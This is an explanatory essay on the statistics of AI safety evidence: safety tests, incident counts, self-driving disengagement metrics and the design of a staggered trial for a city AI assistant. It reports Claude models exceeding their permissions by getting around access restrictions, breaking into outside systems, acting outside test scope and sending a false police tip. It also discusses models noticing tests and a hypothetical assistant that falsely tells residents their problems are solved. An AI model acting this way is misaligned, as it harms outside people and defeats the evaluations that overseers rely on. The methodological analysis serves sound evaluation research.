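A good safety score supports a claim of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have scored worse. In symbols,

odds of low risk after the test = odds before × P(good result | low risk)/P(good result | high risk).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is high-risk, and that a low-risk model would pass the test 95 percent of the time. If a high-risk model would pass 60 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of high risk only to 6.6 percent. If a high-risk model would pass 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers it to 1.2 percent.

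Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, partly because severe misalignment across all situations would probably have come to light. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and tests of the current models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, of the evaluation organization METR, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

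Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. P(good result | high risk) may therefore be large, so the good results are weak evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may notice tests more often than it believes, which would make that probability larger. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, the reviewers also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

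Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Reviewers who can read only the company's account cannot find incidents that the company missed, though they can find gaps in its argument.

A conclusion that models are safe because their capabilities are limited also has to be rechecked with every new generation. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for their safety will depend much more on whether tests can detect a dangerous model. Researchers can estimate this using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. If a test catches 18 of 20 model organisms, the chance that one passes is about 10 percent. That estimate will be too low for other dangerous models if deliberately trained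 misbehavior is easier to detect than misbehavior that arises by accident.

### Counting incidents

Counts of real incidents avoid the artificial setting of a test, but they include only the incidents that someone notices:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected.

If incidents double from 200 to 400 while the share detected falls from 50 to 20 percent, the number of recorded incidents falls from 100 to 80. Detection could fall because agents do more work that nobody reads, or because more capable models leave fewer obvious traces. A better monitoring system detects a larger share of incidents, which makes a safer product look more dangerous.

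A second, independent source can reveal how much the first one misses. Suppose a company's monitoring system produces the official record, and users also report incidents:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Found by monitoring | 100 | 80 |
| Reported by users | 60 | 60 |
| In both | 30 | 12 |
| Share of user reports that monitoring also found | 50 percent | 20 percent |
| Estimated total | 100/0.5 = 200 | 80/0.2 = 400 |

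Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that monitoring is as likely to find an incident that users reported as one they didn't. But both sources will tend to catch conspicuous incidents. If that raised the overlap in the second year to 24, the estimate would be only 200, and the doubling would go unnoticed.

Incident counts can also be too low at first because incidents are discovered late. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data and web access. In one case from July, according to Fortune and The Business Times, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police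 website, which marked it as spam. The incident took two months to be detected and reported, a delay the police called "unacceptable", so a count of July's incidents made in August would have missed it.

Delays in learning about incidents make the most recent months look safest. If 40 incidents happen every month and only half become known before the next month begins, a count at the end of December will show about 20 for December and closer to 40 for the spring, although nothing has improved.

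Incident counts also depend on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The scan had overlooked some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, turned up in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

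Finding the four incidents again is only a small check on detection, because a search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weaker evidence about how well the search detects other kinds of incidents. Some detection failures also last a long time. The blog commentary on the August report mentions a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, which automatically filter dangerous content.

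If customers or regulators judge companies by their incident counts, a company that searches 481 million transcripts will look worse than one that doesn't search. Companies should therefore report how much they searched, and how, along with the count. They should also report the number of tasks. If incidents double while the number of tasks quadruples, each task has become half as likely to go wrong, although the total harm may still have doubled.

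A controlled test has a known number of runs, so it can give an incident rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope, affecting real people and organizations, in 9 of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute. That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent. The rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the institute had allowed internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

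### Disengagements of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a longer record of a disputed safety indicator. Under rules that took effect in 2014, California required companies testing these cars to report *disengagements*, or occasions when the automatic mode fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. Journalists and companies used the reports to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement, and many readers took this as a ranking of safety.

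The trouble is that the number depends on the test driver as well as the car. Per 1,000 miles,

disengagements = h × t + u and crashes = h × (1 − t),

where h is how often the car would crash if nobody intervened, t is the share of those cases in which the driver takes over in time, and u is the number of takeovers that turn out to be unnecessary. With invented numbers, two companies could have equally good cars and very different records:

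| | h | t | u | Disengagements | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious drivers | 1 | 0.99 | 4 | 4.99 | 0.01 |
| Relaxed drivers | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The company with relaxed drivers has less than a fifth as many disengagements but ten times as many crashes. If it became known for its low disengagement rate, its competitors would have a reason to tell their own drivers to wait longer before taking over.

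Companies also decide what to count. For 2018, Apple reported about one disengagement per mile. In the middle of that year, it began to count only "important disengagements", and by that standard it had 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. The cars may have improved, but most of the difference must come from the new definition.

Disengagement rates also depend on the route, since a car on quiet suburban roads meets fewer difficulties than one in central San Francisco. The rates can also be based on very few disengagements. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement per 18,050 miles and Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported one per 13,219. Baidu had only 6 disengagements, so its true rate could have been anywhere from one per 8,000 miles to one per 49,000. Waymo said publicly in 2020 that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities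 and did not distinguish it from others. Waymo had an interest in saying so, but its reported rate falls within Baidu's range, which supports the complaint. The rate is more useful to a single company checking whether its software has improved, if its routes, drivers and definition of a disengagement stay the same.

Crashes are closer to what people care about, and serious ones are nearly always recorded, but they are also rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. If the developer changes the software along the way, those miles combine results from different versions of the system.

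## Designing a study that can tell the explanations apart

Each of these tests leaves open some explanations that another could rule out, so it helps to plan several together before the AI is introduced. Suppose a city introduces an AI assistant, district by district, for public services such as permits and parking fines. A year later, average satisfaction in the first districts has risen from 6.8 to 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

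### Before the launch

The city first writes down what a higher score should mean: "Residents get the help they need more often, faster or with less trouble." It also lists results that would count against this reading, such as solving no more problems than before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, asks researchers to do both before they collect data, and to choose one main outcome. Otherwise almost any result can seem to confirm success, because the city could attribute a rise in satisfaction to better services and a fall to residents becoming more demanding. The guidelines draw on established practice in other fields, but nobody has yet tested whether following them makes AI studies better.

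Next comes the baseline. The city surveys 150 residents in each of its 40 districts before it decides which districts go first, because someone who hears that her district has to wait may mark the city down for it. The baseline also covers how much people already use AI, which the guidelines expect to be one of the strongest influences on the results. The study has five parts:

- Five items, each rated from 0 to 10: "I get an answer quickly", "I am treated politely", "The information I get is correct", "My problem gets solved" and "The city treats me fairly".
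- Two vignettes, such as: "Ana applied for a parking permit. She had to call twice, and it came after nine days."
- A criterion: whether a resident has to contact the city again about the same problem within 60 days.
- An audit indicator: staff from another department read a random sample of closed requests and judge whether the city solved the problem. They don't see the date, the district or the resident's ratings, and the assistant's developer never sees their judgments.
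- Long interviews with 60 residents, before the launch and a year later.

How the city collects the scores also matters. Telephone interviewers used to conduct its satisfaction survey, but the assistant now asks the questions in the first districts, and the 7.3 comes from those responses. The study therefore keeps interviewers in all districts. It also has 800 residents of the first districts answer both an interviewer and the assistant, with half starting with the assistant.

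### The staggered launch

The city draws lots to decide which twenty districts get the assistant now and which twenty get it a year later. The waiting districts show what would have happened without the assistant, including any change in how people everywhere use the scale.

Some clinical researchers have already combined invariance tests with a comparison group. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed four trials in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*. After online therapy for insomnia, patients' answers about difficulty staying asleep had improved by 0.75 standard deviations more than their other answers implied. The control group showed no significant shift. Correcting for the shift in the treated group reduced its overall improvement from 1.92 to 1.75 standard deviations. In a trial with diabetes patients, depressed mood became less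 closely tied to the rest of a depression scale, but this happened in both groups. Without the control group, the researchers could easily have attributed the change to the therapy.

The city has to compare all residents of the launch districts with all residents of the waiting districts, including those who never use the assistant, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. If 40 percent of launch-district residents use it and it affects only them, an average effect of 0.3 points across all residents means an average effect of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 points among users.

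Even when districts are chosen by lot, the assistant can affect those still waiting for it. People there may use it through a relative's account, and staff may work harder to show they can do without it. The developer may also update the model halfway through the year. The city should keep one version in service, or at least record every change.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results expected if a single explanation accounted for the whole rise. "Gamed" means the developer trained the assistant on ratings, and it learned to assure people that their problem was solved when it wasn't. Results are relative to the waiting districts. Interviewers ask the questions except where the table mentions the assistant. An asterisk marks a result that at least one other explanation also predicts.

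| Explanation | Five items | Vignette ratings | Repeat contacts at a given score | Problems solved (audit) | Assistant's survey compared with interviewers' | Long interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | All rise together* | No change* | About the same* | More* | Same scores* | Service got better |
| Changed standards | All rise together* | Rise | More* | No change* | Same scores* | Same service, milder judgment |
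| Some items changed | A few stand out* | No change* | More* | No change* | Same scores* | New reading of those items |
| Indicator gamed | A few stand out* | No change* | More* | No change* | Assistant's may be higher* | Reassured, but problem remains |
| Concern changed | All rise together* | No change* | About the same* | More* | Same scores* | Needs that no item covers |
| Scoring changed | No rise | No change* | About the same* | No change* | Assistant's are higher* | Answers depend on who asks |

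Real improvement and a changed concern predict the same results everywhere except in the long interviews. The interview column is the only one without an asterisk, but interviews measure the size of an effect poorly. Sébille and colleagues point out that people misremember, say what interviewers seem to want to hear, or cannot describe a change in their standards.

Several explanations can also be true at once, and their effects can partly cancel out. If service improves by 0.5 points while residents become stricter by 0.2, satisfaction rises by 0.3 and the vignette ratings fall by 0.2.

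### The city's results

After a year, 4,000 of the 6,000 residents answer again, 100 in each district. The invented results are:

| Measure | Launch districts | Waiting districts | Difference in change (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, average of five items | 6.8 → 7.2 | 6.8 → 6.9 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| "I get an answer quickly" | +0.8 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| Each of the other four items | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.2 |
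| Vignette ratings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) |
| Repeat contacts at a given score | No change | No change | 0 points (−4 to 4) |
| Problems solved (audit) | 70 → 77 percent | 70 → 71 percent | 6 points (1 to 11) |

The residents who answered both ways reported scores 0.1 points higher to the assistant than to the interviewers. About 0.1 of the official 0.5-point rise therefore comes from who asked the questions, and another 0.1 also occurred in the waiting districts, which leaves 0.3.

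The item about quick answers rose by 0.5 points more than the others, so scalar invariance fails. The extra rise need not be an error. Sébille and colleagues give the example of patients whose ratings of acute pain fall more than their other pain ratings. These patients may have got used to acute pain or taken a painkiller that works only on that kind. The city's records show that the typical wait for an answer fell from two days to a few minutes in the launch districts only, so the extra rise probably reflects a real gain in speed.

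Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) interpret failed tests the same way in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*. Their participants used a coaching chatbot for three months. Those who wanted to become more extraverted reported being much more sociable (by 0.89 standard deviations) but not significantly more assertive or energetic. Scalar invariance failed because sociability had changed and the rest of extraversion had not. However, friends and relatives reported no significant change in sociability, so part of the change may have been in how participants saw themselves.

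The other four items rose together by 0.2, either because service improved in general or because residents rated it more generously. The vignettes suggest that standards stayed the same, but their interval is wide enough that generosity could explain the whole 0.2. Repeat contacts can't distinguish the two explanations either. If each point of satisfaction lowers the chance of a repeat contact by 3 percentage points, even a 0.3-point rise from generosity alone would raise repeat contacts at a given score by less than 1 percentage point, which is too small for the study to detect.

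The audit provides the best evidence of a real improvement, because residents' standards cannot affect it and the developer could not train on it. Its results could still be misleading if the assistant attracted many easy questions that nobody used to ask, so the reviewers should compare requests of the same kind.

The choice of items adds more uncertainty. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) reports simulations in which ignoring that a treatment affects items unequally made standard errors up to 50 percent too small. In the city's data, the five effects (0.7 and four times 0.2) have a standard deviation of 0.22. If the items are a sample of all the questions the city could have asked, this adds a standard error of 0.22/√5 = 0.10. Residents' answers add 0.08, and the vignette correction adds another 0.08. The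 combined standard error is √(0.10² + 0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.15, so the interval for the improvement runs from about 0 to 0.6.

Service in the launch districts probably improved, mostly by getting faster, and the best estimate of the gain is 0.3 points instead of 0.5. The satisfaction data alone barely rule out a gain of zero, but the audit makes zero unlikely. Three things remain undecided. Part of the gain may still come from residents rating more generously. Younger residents may have become stricter and older ones milder, which would leave the average vignette rating unchanged. Finally, in the long interviews, 12 of 40 residents of the launch districts said they wanted to reach a person who could overrule the assistant. Nobody had mentioned this at baseline, and none of the five items covers it.

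### How many people the study needs

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies. At least one response shift was detected in 130 of the studies, but only 16.3 percent of the 4,868 individual tests detected one. Recalibration usually appears as a changed intercept, and most of its median effects were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations.

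Shifts of that size require large samples. The AI guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. For a simple comparison of two groups with an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift, the numbers are:

| Shift in one item, in standard deviations | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
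| 0.2 | 393 | 666 |

The guidelines suggest planning for a main effect of 0.3 to 0.4. A trial planned for an effect of 0.35 would have about 217 people per group, and it would miss an item shift of 0.2 about three times out of four. Testing whether older and younger residents shifted differently takes roughly four times as many people as the main comparison.

The number of people needed also depends on the test. In *Power analyses for measurement model misspecification and response shift detection*, Verdam (2024) used the example of a health questionnaire that 200 people answer twice. A test of the one parameter that had changed would detect a medium-sized shift 85 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a test of all parameters at once. Testing every parameter separately produces false alarms, which is another reason to predict the exposed items in advance. With 200 people, a researcher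 would have only a 26 percent chance of detecting that the basic factor model was wrong in two places. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take 560 people. *Listening to the elephant in the room* gives a rule of thumb of 200 people per group and time point for these models.

Such calculations tend to underestimate how many people are needed. *Rasch models to assess the impact of lack of measurement invariance* notes that simulations often assume a shift in everyone. If only the 40 percent who use the assistant shift by 0.3, the average shift is 0.12, and the city needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many people as it would if everyone shifted by 0.3. The city also has to allow for similarity between neighbors. If 1 percent of the variance lies between districts, 100 residents per district give only as much information as about 50 unrelated people, because the variance of the average grows by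 a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99.

People also drop out. Only 552 of the 1,523 people who began the coaching study completed the second questionnaire, and they were more conscientious than those who left. In the diabetes trial, Verdam and colleagues could use 54 of the 130 patients assigned to therapy but 92 of the 125 in the control group, partly because they excluded patients who had skipped too many sessions. Groups that lose members unevenly may no longer be comparable. The city lost a third of its residents. If those who left the launch districts would have scored 1 point lower than those who stayed, and the waiting districts had no such gap, the gain of 0.3 would disappear. Comparing the two groups' baseline scores would reveal some of this bias, but not bias caused by a bad experience that came later.

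### When no comparison group is left

In August 2025, METR began an experiment with 57 software developers. The developers proposed their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of their tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The estimated time saved was 18 percent for developers from an earlier study and 4 percent for new ones, and both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the missing tasks were those where people expected AI to help most.

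Residents of the waiting districts can also ask a commercial chatbot how to contest a parking fine. If 15 percent of them do, and it helps as much as the city's assistant, the difference in AI use between the districts is 25 percentage points instead of 40, and an effect of 0.75 per user produces a difference of 0.19 between the districts instead of 0.3. The study then measures what the city's assistant adds to the AI people already have. The city may need to know that before paying for the assistant, but it doesn't show how AI as a whole has changed the meaning of satisfaction scores.

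*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares three other designs for studying long-term chatbot use. Randomized trials can establish causes, but they usually last only weeks, lose participants, and may change people's behavior because participants know someone is watching. Field studies capture ordinary use but cannot establish causes, and companies hold most of the data. Simulated users are safe and cheap, but they become unrealistic over long periods and cannot reveal a risk that is absent from the model's training data. A staggered launch combines some of the strengths of randomized trials and field studies, since people use the assistant as they like for a year while its availability in each place is decided by lot.

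Once all 40 districts have the assistant, the city can still randomize updates. That can show whether version 3 changes the scores compared with version 2, but not how either compares with no assistant. Keeping a few districts without the assistant for longer would preserve that comparison, but the people who live there would miss any benefits it brings during that time.

Many cities will start with a long-running satisfaction survey and an assistant already in use. They can still recover part of a baseline. If the survey office kept the answers to each item, not just the averages, researchers can run invariance tests. Closed case files also survive, so reviewers can judge old and new requests in mixed order without knowing the dates. Cities cannot go back and collect vignette ratings from before the assistant, and a then-test is a weak substitute, but vignettes added now will provide a baseline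 for the next change.

### After a failed test

Dropping an item makes sense if interviews show that people now read it differently and if the remaining items still cover the construct. For example, if residents had begun to answer "I am treated politely" with the assistant's tone in mind, although the city meant its staff, the city could drop that item and recalculate earlier years' scores without it. Dropping the item about quick answers would be a mistake because it would hide the assistant's clearest benefit. Under the guidelines, researchers who change a measure during a study should report both the original and the revised results.

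If the tests can't show which correction is right, the city should publish a range. It could report a gain of 0.3 points on all five items and 0.2 without the item about speed, together with the interval from 0 to 0.6. A council that would keep the assistant for any gain above 0.1 would then know that the evidence favors keeping it but isn't conclusive.

The city can also narrow its claim to what it measured. Over one year, satisfaction with five aspects of service rose by about 0.3 points more in districts with the assistant than in districts without it, and answers came much faster. The claim that residents are more satisfied with public services is too broad, because nobody has measured whether they can reach a person. Before the next survey, the city should add a question about this and collect a baseline in districts still waiting for the assistant.

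The strongest response is to stop using the indicator as a target. If ratings rose by a full point but the audit found no increase in solved problems, the developer should stop training on the ratings, and the city should stop tying payments to them. This rule is easier to enforce if the contract states it before the launch. The city could still collect the ratings to find out where residents are unhappy. Paying for audited cases instead would make the audit a target too.
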